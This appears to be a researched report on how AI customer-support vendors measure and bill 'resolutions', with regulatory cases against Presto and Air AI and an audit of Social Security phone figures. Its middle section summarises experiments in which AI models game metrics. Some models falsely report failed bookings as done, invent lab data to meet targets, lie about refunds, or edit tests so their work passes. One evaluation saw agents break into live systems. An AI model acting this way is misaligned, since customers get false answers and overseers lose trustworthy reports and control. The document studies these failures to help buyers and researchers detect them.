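In the retailer's week, 600 conversations ended without staff, of which 350 were solved and 250 were not. Suppose the judging model has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 60%, both invented figures. It would count 329 of the solved cases and 100 of the unsolved ones as verified resolutions, so 23% of the 429 verified resolutions would be unsolved. The other 171 conversations would count as contained resolutions, and 150 of those would be unsolved.

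This is still much better than counting a customer's silence as a resolution. The retailer's true resolution rate is 38.9%. Counting every conversation that ends without staff gives 66.7%, while counting only verified resolutions gives 47.7%, so using the judge removes about two thirds of the overstatement.

This invented judge is correct about 80% of the time (479 ÷ 600), within the range Atreya and colleagues found for objective criteria. So a vendor could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy for a judge that passes 40% of unsolved cases. Buyers need to see the two error rates separately.

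Real data suggest that 40% may not be pessimistic. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) had GPT-5.4 estimate customers' satisfaction from the text of 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform that used Intercom and Fin. Among the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated, the model identified only 31% of those with a low rating (1 to 3 out of 5) and wrongly marked 3% of the others as low. A judge of resolutions with the same error rates would pass 97% of the retailer's solved cases and 69% of the unsolved ones, which would produce 512 verified resolutions, about a third of them unsolved.

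That is only a rough comparison. Satisfaction isn't the same as resolution, few customers left ratings, and Potteiger works for a company that sells this kind of analysis. The comparison could also overstate the judge's accuracy, since a customer who believes a wrong answer may give it five stars.

The verified label is also less reliable for companies whose support agents solve a smaller share of their cases. With the invented error rates, about 5% of verified resolutions would be unsolved cases if the support agent had solved 540 of the 600 cases, and 50% if it had solved 180.

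A company that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

solved = (verified − (1 − specificity) × total) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, this gives (429 − 240) ÷ 0.54 = 350. To estimate the rates, the company would have to check a sample of conversations against its own records. A second model reading the same transcripts would not be enough, because the judge's errors are not spread evenly. The 100 unsolved cases the judge passed might include 80 of the 100 customers who believe a wrong answer, and only 20 of the 150 who gave up or came back. The second model would probably miss most of the same 80.

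### A headline rate that includes the failures

When Zendesk introduced the new tiers, it also changed its headline figure, the automated resolution rate. The rate used to be verified resolutions divided by all conversations, including unassisted ones and escalations. According to Zendesk, the numerator now also includes contained resolutions. If none of the retailer's 900 conversations were unassisted, its rate would rise from 47.7% to 66.7% without any change in the service.

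Zendesk's reason is that companies want to see how much work their support agents handle. The new rate is a reasonable measure of that work but a poor measure of resolution. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* (2025) told companies not to count "a timed out chat" as a resolution, yet a contained resolution can be a chat that timed out and that Zendesk's own model then did not verify as resolved.

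Zendesk is also applying the new definitions to up to two years of past conversations, so older months will show the higher rate too. Dashboards still list verified resolutions separately, so a company can work out the old rate from them.

### When the vendor's model sets the bill

In its press release of 19 May 2026, Zendesk describes every charged resolution as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". That model is separate from the support agent, but Zendesk supplies both and earns more when the evaluation model is lenient. At $1.50 per resolution, the retailer's 429 verified resolutions would cost $643.50 before any allowance, including $150 for unsolved cases. If an update led the evaluation model to pass 50% of unsolved cases instead of 40%, the weekly bill would rise by $37.50. This could happen without anyone at Zendesk intending it, and the retailer would have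 trouble noticing.

Some things do restrain Zendesk. It earns nothing from conversations that fail the check, so it can also increase its revenue by improving the support agent. Companies that deploy the agent have more evidence for disputing a charge than they did in 2024. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) added a table listing the ticket number, automation type and time of each resolution counted in a company's usage. The data start on 4 March 2026, and Zendesk keeps them for up to two years. Zendesk also shows which tier each conversation received and why.

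A company can therefore pick 50 charged conversations and read them. Some may have no ticket number, because Zendesk creates tickets for these conversations only if the company has turned that feature on. A reader who checks the transcripts but not the company's payment records will miss the same unpaid refunds that the judge misses.

Disputing small charges may not be worth the effort. One customer in the 2024 thread estimated that it would take $100 worth of time to get $10 of false charges removed. Zendesk answered that it had gone to great lengths to ensure "industry leading accuracy rates", but gave no figure. If Zendesk published the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured against companies' own records, buyers could estimate how many of the resolutions they pay for are real.

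## Experiments on agents rewarded for closing cases or pleasing users

A lenient judge can raise a vendor's count even if the support agent's behavior doesn't change. The agent can also raise the count, for instance by answering questions it should have passed to staff. Containment and resolution rates are both closure rates, because they rise when more conversations end without staff. Gaming a closure rate means raising it without solving more cases.

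### Who can game the rate, and how

The deploying company can lower the handoff rate by making staff harder to reach. It might remove the button that asks for a person, or make customers explain their problem twice before a transfer. This can happen without any plan to mislead, as it did at Salesforce. Its handoff rate was 1% early on, when frustrated customers couldn't get past the software.

Vendors can tune a support agent to raise its resolution rate. Engineers change the agent's instructions, its threshold for a handoff or the underlying language model, try each version on live conversations, and keep the one with the highest rate. If the rate counts some wrong answers as resolutions, a version can score highest by producing more of them, even if nobody at the vendor intends or notices it.

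The model can also find a shortcut itself. It may learn one from training that rewards closed or well-rated conversations, or take one without such training because its instructions mention a target it can't reach honestly.

The remedy depends on the cause. A company that has hidden the button for reaching staff can restore it. If the vendor's tuning or the model is the cause, the settings may look reasonable, and the company will find the problem only by checking the conversations and its own records.

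| Behaviour | Why the rate rises | Counts it can inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing instead of handing off | A customer who believes the guess leaves | Containment, assumed and verified resolutions |
| Answering before understanding the problem | The customer may leave after a general answer, which Intercom charges for, but not after a clarifying question | Assumed resolutions |
| Discouraging requests for staff | Some customers give up | Containment, assumed resolutions |
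| Coaxing a "thanks" | A polite reply looks like confirmation | Confirmed and verified resolutions |
| Reporting an action as done when it isn't | The customer has no reason to write again until the refund fails to arrive | All of them |

Deployed support agents have invented answers. For example, the one used by Cursor, a code editor, told customers about a company rule that didn't exist. But an invented rule alone isn't evidence of gaming a metric, since a model can make the same mistake when nobody is counting resolutions.

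The experiments on gaming used simulated customers, simulated businesses or programming tasks. They show that models can behave in several of these ways, sometimes without being told to, but they can't show how often support agents do so with real customers or how much of any vendor's advertised rate results from it.

### The incentive to guess

Suppose a support agent can't find the answer to a customer's question. If it admits this and hands the conversation to staff, it adds nothing to the resolution rate, and the vendor usually earns nothing. If it guesses, the guess is right with probability p. If the guess is wrong, the customer still leaves without asking for more help with probability s. Assuming that every customer who gets a right answer leaves satisfied, the expected number of resolutions from one guess is:

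p + (1 − p) × s

If the guess has a 10% chance of being right (p = 0.1) and 40% of customers leave after a wrong answer (s = 0.4), the chance that it counts as a resolution is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. At $0.99 per resolution, the vendor can expect to earn about 46 cents from the guess, of which only about 10 cents comes from being right. A guess scores better than a handoff whenever p or s is above zero.

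A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If the vendor earned nothing for a wrong answer and also paid a penalty equal to the price of one resolution, guessing would be worthwhile only when the guess was more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of three times the price, the guess would need a 75% chance of being right. But the deploying company would have to find the wrong answers, and customers who believe them don't complain.

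AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, does know which answers are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, from the independent firm that runs the test, its main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong guesses and has no penalty for declining to answer. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it guessed instead of declining:

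hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

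A model that answers more questions correctly isn't necessarily more likely to decline the ones it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on most of the remaining questions. A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model is good either. The very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on one of the firm's lists, at 1%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

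Wrong guesses could raise the retailer's resolution rate. Suppose that 100 of its 900 conversations contain a question the model can't answer correctly, and that half the customers who receive a wrong guess leave quietly, so their conversations count as resolved. A model that guesses on 59% of these questions would add about 30 resolutions, or 3.3 percentage points, while one that guesses on 4% would add 2, or 0.2 points. All of these extra resolutions would be wrong answers, but a vendor comparing only resolution rates would lean towards the first model.

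The gap should be smaller in practice. AA-Omniscience covers a broad range of topics, whereas a support agent can search the company's own help articles, and some products check an answer against those articles before sending it. These safeguards are weakest when the articles don't contain the answer, and even the best model in Dialpad's test sometimes failed to recognise when they didn't.

### A booking agent trained on customer ratings

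In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to write more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

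In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see. If the model mentioned the error, the user tended to give a bad rating. The model learned three ways to avoid that:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It raised doubts about the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.
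- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, and asked for more information.

A false report of success would also count as a resolution under most vendors' rules. Questioning the plan could work just as well in customer support. A customer talked out of a refund might leave politely, and a judge reading the transcript might find nothing wrong.

The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking agent no longer learned to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was much worse at recognising.

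A vendor that trained its support agent on verified resolutions could run into the same problem. The model that judges resolutions would filter the training data, so the agent would learn from any failures that model missed. The experiment doesn't show that Zendesk or any other vendor trains this way.

Such behaviour can also be hard to find. In a separate setting, where users asked for personal advice, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users and give harmful advice only to them. If a support agent misled 2% of customers, a random sample of 50 conversations would include none of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

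The experiment made gaming the ratings unusually attractive. Every booking failed, so the model could never earn a good rating by doing what the user asked. The error message also told it not to suggest a certain kind of action afterwards, leaving it little to offer. The simulated users were language models, and the researchers designed their ratings to be easy to exploit. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by current standards.

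Later work supports the idea that a model's chance of succeeding honestly affects whether it cheats. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them change the tests that marked their work. Both models tried to cheat and failed, then solved the problems honestly, then went back to cheating when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly. If support agents learn in a similar way, the risk of cheating would be greatest in difficult cases such as billing disputes.

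Advani's simulated support conversations showed that models can report a success that never happened even without training on customer ratings. A model may simply fail to notice that a task is incomplete. Experiments that give a model a target and forbid the easiest way to reach it are better at distinguishing such mistakes from deliberate behavior.

### Models given a target to meet

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which a model's success depends on a performance target. Each model receives a role, rules to follow, a task and access to a simulated computer system. The first version of the paper appeared in December, and a revised version covers 12 newer models.

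In one scenario, the model recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the patients on file qualify, while another 25 have laboratory results just above the limit. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, had no evidence that those 25 results were wrong, but it described them as likely data entry errors, replaced them with invented values and met the target.

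Four models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation if the median judge rated it an intentional breach of the rules. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models had rates of at least 25%. The rate was 21.2% for GPT-5.5 and 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the model to achieve the result and one that only mentioned that the result was important. Across the 473 pairs in which both runs were valid, models broke the rules in about 34% of the runs with an order and 29% of the runs without one. A company that only mentions its target resolution rate in a support agent's instructions may therefore not be much safer than one that orders the agent to reach it.

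Few of the violations occurred because a model did not know the rules. Li and colleagues asked each model to assess its own runs afterwards, and seven of the 11 models with violations recognised at least 82% of theirs as unethical. A model's ability to identify misconduct in a review is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid the same misconduct at work.

Small differences in the setting also changed how often models broke the rules. In two scenarios, models had to check experimental data and write up the results, with nearly the same actions available. They broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A support agent that follows the rules for an airline therefore might not follow them for a bank.

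Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in practice. Almost half the scenarios concern healthcare, and none of the six subject areas is customer support. No human checked the judges' scores, although in 96.5% of runs at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was a violation. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

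Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models as business operators, created a simulation called Vending-Bench. In it, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 4.7 among the models that behaved deceptively in pursuit of that goal, even though the same model passed 80 runs of a different test for misconduct.

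The example closest to customer support involves an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the business magazine Inc., the model turned $500 into about $8,017, partly by lying to customers about refunds. It once offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and didn't pay.

In a support log, that conversation would probably count as a resolution under both Intercom's and Zendesk's rules. But Vending-Bench didn't reward closed conversations. The model saved money by withholding the refund, whereas a closure rate would reward it for promising the refund.

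Newer versions have not improved steadily. Andon Labs found no deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.8 in May 2026, although that model also made less money. The refund problem returned with the later Claude Opus 5, which paid customers $8.54 in total over six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money with no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so withholding them wasn't necessary for good results.

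Li and colleagues also found no steady progress. When they compared nine models with their predecessors, the violation rate had fallen in five product families and risen in four, although most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest increases were for Grok, from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT, from 6.3% to 21.2%. A company whose vendor switches to a newer model can't assume that its earlier checks still apply.

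### Compensation before the facts

Complaints are a good test of whether a support agent answers before it understands the problem. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. A simulated customer starts with a brief complaint and reveals more depending on how the support agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a solution or gives up.

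The researchers recorded when three of the models first offered compensation, and how much of the customer's story had come out by then.

| Model | Conversations with an offer in the first reply | Share of the customer's story known at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 15.9% |

Nobody had rewarded these models for closing cases quickly. Ng and colleagues interpret the early offers as an easy way to close the complaint. An early offer can be sensible, such as when a meal arrives an hour late and the customer only wants a small credit. But when the models received the whole story at the start, they handled complaints better and offered somewhat more compensation. Their weakness was therefore in finding out what had happened rather than in offering compensation.

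The study also shows how a closure rate could favour the wrong model. Another model, GPT-5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how fairly the support agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process and whether the remedy was appropriate. These are the results for retail complaints:

| Model | Customers who accepted a solution | Average quality score | Average compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
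| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 3.68 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 3.30 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0% | 2.67 | 11.0 |

A shop choosing by acceptance rate alone would pick Qwen3-32B over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and would get lower-quality handling and pay 63% more in compensation. Llama 3.3 70B scored a full point lower than DeepSeek on quality, but its acceptance rate was only about four percentage points lower.

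The models also tended to wait when customers were passive, instead of asking what was wrong, and gave in too easily when customers were aggressive. Cases with passive customers seem especially likely to be counted as assumed resolutions, because these customers may leave without explaining the real problem or objecting to the answer.

Training can also improve this behaviour. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on hand-picked good conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies chosen to target the weaknesses they had found. Its quality score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, acceptance rose from 78.6% to 95.8%, and average compensation fell by 48%. Williams and colleagues had instead used user ratings to choose training conversations. Selecting examples by hand takes more work, but a vendor could do it for the kinds of case its support agent handles worst.

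The customers were simulated, and the benchmark included no comparison with human staff. It also left out most of what a real support agent works with, including full company policies and access to payment systems. GPT-5 was both a tested model and the main judge, though the researchers checked the rankings with three other judges and compared the scores with human ratings. Most of the tested models are no longer current.

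### A way to report a problem

A support agent that can't solve a case honestly needs another option. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested this with programming tasks in August 2026. Eight models worked on nine problems whose automatic checkers were faulty, so a correct program could fail. A model could game the checker by writing the expected outputs directly into its program or by editing the test files.

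Gomez compared five conditions, with 360 runs in each:

| What the model received | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting problems to an independent authority | 15.0% |
| A written policy naming the forbidden methods | 9.7% |
| The reporting tool and the written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models completely stopped gaming the checker. The models solved 52.5% of problems, about the same as before (50.6%), so they weren't filing reports instead of solving problems they could solve. In 98.7% of the runs in which a model filed a report, it didn't game the checker.

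The benefit was uneven, with all the remaining gaming coming from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gamed the checker less often when it had both the tool and the policy, but more often when it had just one of them. Gomez had also left out six models that rarely cheated, so the 23.6% starting rate is higher than it would be for a typical group. Nine problems are too few to say how well the method would work elsewhere.

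*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) also found that a short instruction not to cheat had little effect. Agents built statistical models from data that contained an optional shortcut, and the judges found cheating in 57.1% of runs. Warning the agents against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average, and one AI model cheated slightly more often. A line such as "never guess" is probably worth including in a support agent's instructions, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

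The nearest equivalent to Gomez's reporting tool in customer support is the handoff. Gomez's results suggest that a support agent should be able to hand off a case at any time and should have written rules about what it must not claim or promise. However, reporting had no downside in any of the five conditions. Under outcome pricing, an unplanned handoff usually earns the vendor nothing, so a vendor tuning for revenue would have a reason to make handoffs rarer. Intercom charges for planned handoffs, which removes part of that incentive, but the incentive remains for unplanned ones.

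Gomez also describes a much more serious failure from a security evaluation at OpenAI. Some of the tasks were impossible as configured, and instead of reporting the faults, the agents looked for workarounds and broke into the live systems of a major AI platform. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing patterns.

### When the test is wrong

A faulty measure can also count good work as a failure. The checkers in Gomez's problems rejected some valid solutions because they were written for a different solution or used incorrect test data. To count how many problems the models had actually solved, Gomez had two models write separate checks from the problem statements alone, and gave credit for correct programs that the original checkers had failed. One of the two, Claude Fable 5, was also one of the eight models being tested, but its checks agreed closely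 with those of GLM-5.2, which was not.

The same thing could easily happen in a test of customer support. Suppose an airline doesn't allow changes to its cheapest tickets, and a benchmark passes the support agent only if it refuses a customer who asks for a change. The agent finds that the rules allow the customer to pay for an upgrade and then change the flight. The customer is happy to pay, and the airline loses nothing. The benchmark would still record a failure, and a vendor that trained its agent on the benchmark would teach it to stop looking for such solutions.

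## Presto Voice and the workers left out of the automation rate

A company can also report a high automation rate by not counting some of the people who do the work. Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company in California, told investors that its drive-through ordering software handled at least 95% of orders without intervention. Workers abroad entered every order in the first version based on Presto's own technology.

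The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, settled a case against Presto over these claims on 14 January 2025. Most of the detail here comes from the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, and no court has tested them.

### Who entered the orders

Presto's main product used to be a tablet for paying at the restaurant table. In 2021, as it prepared to go public by merging with a listed shell company, it turned to AI products. It had no voice technology of its own ready to sell, so it licensed Hi Auto's and installed it at Checkers fast-food restaurants under the name Presto Voice.

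In September 2022 Presto began installing its own technology for other customers. Speech recognition turned the diner's words into text, and a worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere read the text and entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the diner. The system could not process an order without the worker. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants, which could complete some orders without a worker.

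| Version of Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that remote workers entered | Rate Presto reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's technology | November 2021 or earlier | Unknown, though Presto's executives knew that people gave some support | 95% to 99% "automated order completion" |
| Presto's first version | September 2022 | 100% | Over 95% "non-intervention" |
| Presto's advanced version | June 2023 | About 70% | 85% "non-intervention" in December 2023, averaged over both of Presto's own versions |

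Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto also claimed in five filings for share offerings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking.

### A narrow meaning of "human"

Presto (2023) eventually explained that its non-intervention rate measures how often the system handles an order without restaurant staff needing to take over. The rate ignores Presto's own remote workers:

non-intervention rate = orders that restaurant staff did not take over ÷ all orders

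Suppose 100 diners place orders, remote workers enter all 100, and restaurant staff take over 5 of them. The non-intervention rate is 95%, but the share of orders completed without any human help is 0%. The remote workers also raise the non-intervention rate, because without them Presto's first version could not have completed any orders and restaurant staff would have had to take all 100.

This rate is useful to a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often staff must stop other work to take an order. If the remote worker enters the order correctly, the diner gets the right meal and the restaurant saves some labour. So a high rate could accompany good service.

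Investors needed to know how much human work Presto would have to pay for as it added restaurants. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2023, Presto said it expected its workers' input to keep falling, "further improving our own economics". One analyst who covered the company had thought the reported rates counted only orders handled without human intervention, and did not learn how many orders involved people until a filing in November 2023.

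### Figures from a supplier

The earliest rates had a different fault. They came from Hi Auto, whose technology every Presto Voice unit used at the time, and Presto had not independently verified them. Presto also did not know in any detail how much human help Hi Auto needed to achieve them. It told investors none of this and described the technology as its own.

The SEC did not find that Hi Auto's figures were wrong, but Presto had no good basis for telling investors that the product eliminated human order taking. A clearer definition of "human" would not have fixed that, because Presto would still have had to check Hi Auto's records, or tell investors where the figures came from and that it had not checked them.

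A company that deploys a support agent is in a similar position if it repeats the vendor's resolution rate to its own shareholders without checking it.

### What Presto's executives wrote

The order quotes internal messages showing that executives understood the role of the remote workers and the risk of confusion. In January 2022, before Presto had installed any of its own technology, one executive wrote that accuracy "can even get to 95% or more with humans". When the conversation turned the next day to switching to Presto's own system, the answer was to do so only once the company had "nailed" the use of human workers.

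In October 2022 a senior executive told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". The executives then discussed what term to use instead. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". That month, Presto claimed in a published investor presentation that its non-intervention rate was consistently above 95%.

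Presto started correcting these claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders. In November it added that over 70% of orders needed their help. Four weeks later it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that most locations needed a worker for every order.

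Even under Presto's narrow definition, the average non-intervention rate in the December filing was 85%, and only certain restaurants reached 95% or more.

According to the SEC, Presto had no established process for drafting or reviewing its regular filings, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. Several senior executives had raised concerns, but nobody had the job of making sure the filings reflected them.

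### Fewer interventions and more mistakes

In May 2024 Presto announced a test of Pure AI, a version with no remote workers. It would pass an order to restaurant staff only when it determined that it could not process the order itself. Presto complained that remote workers could step in "before the AI has a chance to complete the order". On the earlier earnings call, it had promised that remote workers would "always play a role in ensuring order accuracy".

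In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, interim chief executive Gee Lefevre said Presto had changed the software's confidence settings to "let it go further down the road". He argued that remote workers stepped in too often, which made the software look less capable than it was and kept it from learning from unusual orders.

A confidence setting determines how high the software's confidence score must be for it to continue without human help. Lowering the setting reduces interventions, but the additional orders the software handles alone have lower confidence scores, so errors can increase. Suppose a restaurant takes 1,000 orders, 800 simple and 200 complicated. The software gets 2% of the simple orders and 30% of the complicated ones wrong, while people get 2% of both kinds wrong.

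| | Cautious setting | Freer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated orders passed to people | 200 | 50 |
| Non-intervention rate | 80% | 95% |
| Software's errors on simple orders | 16 | 16 |
| Software's errors on complicated orders | 0 | 45 |
| People's errors | 4 | 1 |
| Orders that are wrong | 20 (2%) | 62 (6.2%) |

The non-intervention rate rises by 15 percentage points while the number of wrong orders triples. The software's high-confidence mistakes never trigger an intervention under either setting.

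Lefevre could still be right. If the software got only 2% of the extra 150 orders wrong, the total would stay at 20, and people would have been stepping in unnecessarily. The non-intervention rate would be 95% in both cases, so Presto would have to publish an error rate to settle the question. Presto had warned restaurants that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first. Lefevre later called Pure AI's efficiency "significantly higher" than that of the version with remote workers, but declined to give exact numbers.

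Support agents also have a setting that controls when they hand off to a person, but their mistakes can take longer to notice. A diner who gets the wrong burger usually finds out within minutes, while a support customer may go on believing a wrong answer. Drive-through orders also come from a fixed menu, whereas a support agent may have to interpret a policy or investigate a missing payment. A vendor that sets its support agent to hand off less often therefore has more need than a drive-through vendor to check the answers afterwards.

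### Air AI and the promise to replace staff

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with misleading claims made to buyers, including small businesses, sued Air AI in August 2025. Air AI sold business coaching and software for holding phone conversations. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company marketed the software as able to replace customer service representatives and do "the entire job of a full time agent".

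The FTC alleged that the software often could not place a call, schedule an appointment, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. Buyers had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask, and some never got access to the software at all. One buyer spent months building a test version for a construction company. The test version read out parts of the script not meant for callers, hung up moments after people answered, and made up answers to questions the script didn't cover.

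Much of the case concerned other promises. Air AI charged between $15,000 and $100,000 for its packages and for licences to resell the software. The FTC alleged that it took in about $19 million using false earnings claims and refund guarantees that it rarely honoured. The case is therefore extreme and is weak evidence about established vendors. Many of the alleged faults would also have been obvious to anyone who tried the software, unlike wrong answers counted as resolutions.

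The case ended in a settlement, and the court entered the agreed order on 31 March 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting the performance of any product. They neither admit nor deny the allegations, apart from a few points stated in the order. The judgment is for $18 million, but they have to pay only $50,000 unless they misstated their finances or fail to pay. The FTC attributed the reduction to their inability to pay the full amount.

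The FTC has also pursued suppliers whose marketing misled another company's customers. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FTC accused the smaller firms of giving Cox the misleading marketing materials. A vendor could face a similar charge if a reseller repeats its misleading figure.

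### When a performance figure is legally misleading

The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act. That section prohibits obtaining money in the sale of securities by misstating a material fact or omitting one that investors need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. While Presto's claims were in circulation, the merger raised about $55.5 million from investors, and a later private share sale raised another $9.5 million.

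A company can break this rule with a correctly calculated rate. A 95% non-intervention rate may be accurate, but calling it "automated order completion" suggests that no person was involved, and investors would care that people were. The SEC didn't have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone, because negligence is enough under this section. The executives' messages strengthened the case, but a company whose executives had never noticed the ambiguity could also be liable.

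A partial disclosure does not necessarily protect a company either. Presto had mentioned its supplier Hi Auto in some filings, but the SEC found that these mentions did not tell investors how heavily Presto relied on it.

The SEC (2025) ordered Presto to stop violating the rules but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and its initial steps to correct its disclosures. Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, also cites the company's financial condition, which the order mentions. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier. The order did not compensate investors, and it does not cover diners who got the wrong meal. Customers who receive a wrong answer from a support agent have to rely on other laws.

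The findings also don't bind any other company, so they don't settle whether another vendor's resolution rate is misleading. Intercom and Zendesk publish their counting rules, which puts them in a better position than Presto, whose definition came out only after the investigation began. But a vendor that told investors its software had solved 76% of customers' problems would still be taking a greater risk than one that reported a 76% resolution rate and explained beside it that the rate counts a customer's silence as a resolution.

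## The US Social Security phone line and calls counted as served

Presto repeated a supplier's figures without checking them. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, agreed to an audit of its phone figures, and the auditors found them accurate. But those figures don't show whether callers who dealt only with the automated system got what they needed.

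Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the Social Security Administration's (SSA) phone service, requested the audit in July 2025, and SSA Commissioner Frank Bisignano agreed to it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General published the results that December in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

### What the agency counted

The agency's national 800 number received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

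| How the call ended | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| Staff handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| Busy signal | 3 million | 3% |

The agency adds the first two rows and reports 68 million callers "served", 65% more than the year before. Automation accounts for about half of them, having grown from around 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025.

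These figures imply that the whole increase came from automation. A 65% rise to 68 million means the agency served about 41 million callers in 2024. Automation handled fewer than 4 million of them, and staff handled more than 37 million. In 2025 staff handled 33 million. The fall in staff calls is less certain than the growth in automated ones, because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system and the inspectors did not check them.

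Callers can use the automated system to order a replacement Medicare card or check the status of a claim. The system also has a bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions, so it is much more limited than the support agents Intercom and Zendesk sell. The agency counts a call as handled by automation if the caller received a response or completed a task and did not go on to speak to staff. This is close to containment, which doesn't measure whether the problem was solved. The agency can check its records to see whether it sent a Medicare card, but a caller who hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up also seems to count as served.

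Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address counted twice. The audit confirms the automated count only from May onwards. In September automation handled 1.6 million calls, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. That was 31% of the 5.1 million callers served that month. Demand had fallen since the spring and more staff were answering the phones, so the new counting method may explain only part of the difference from the yearly average.

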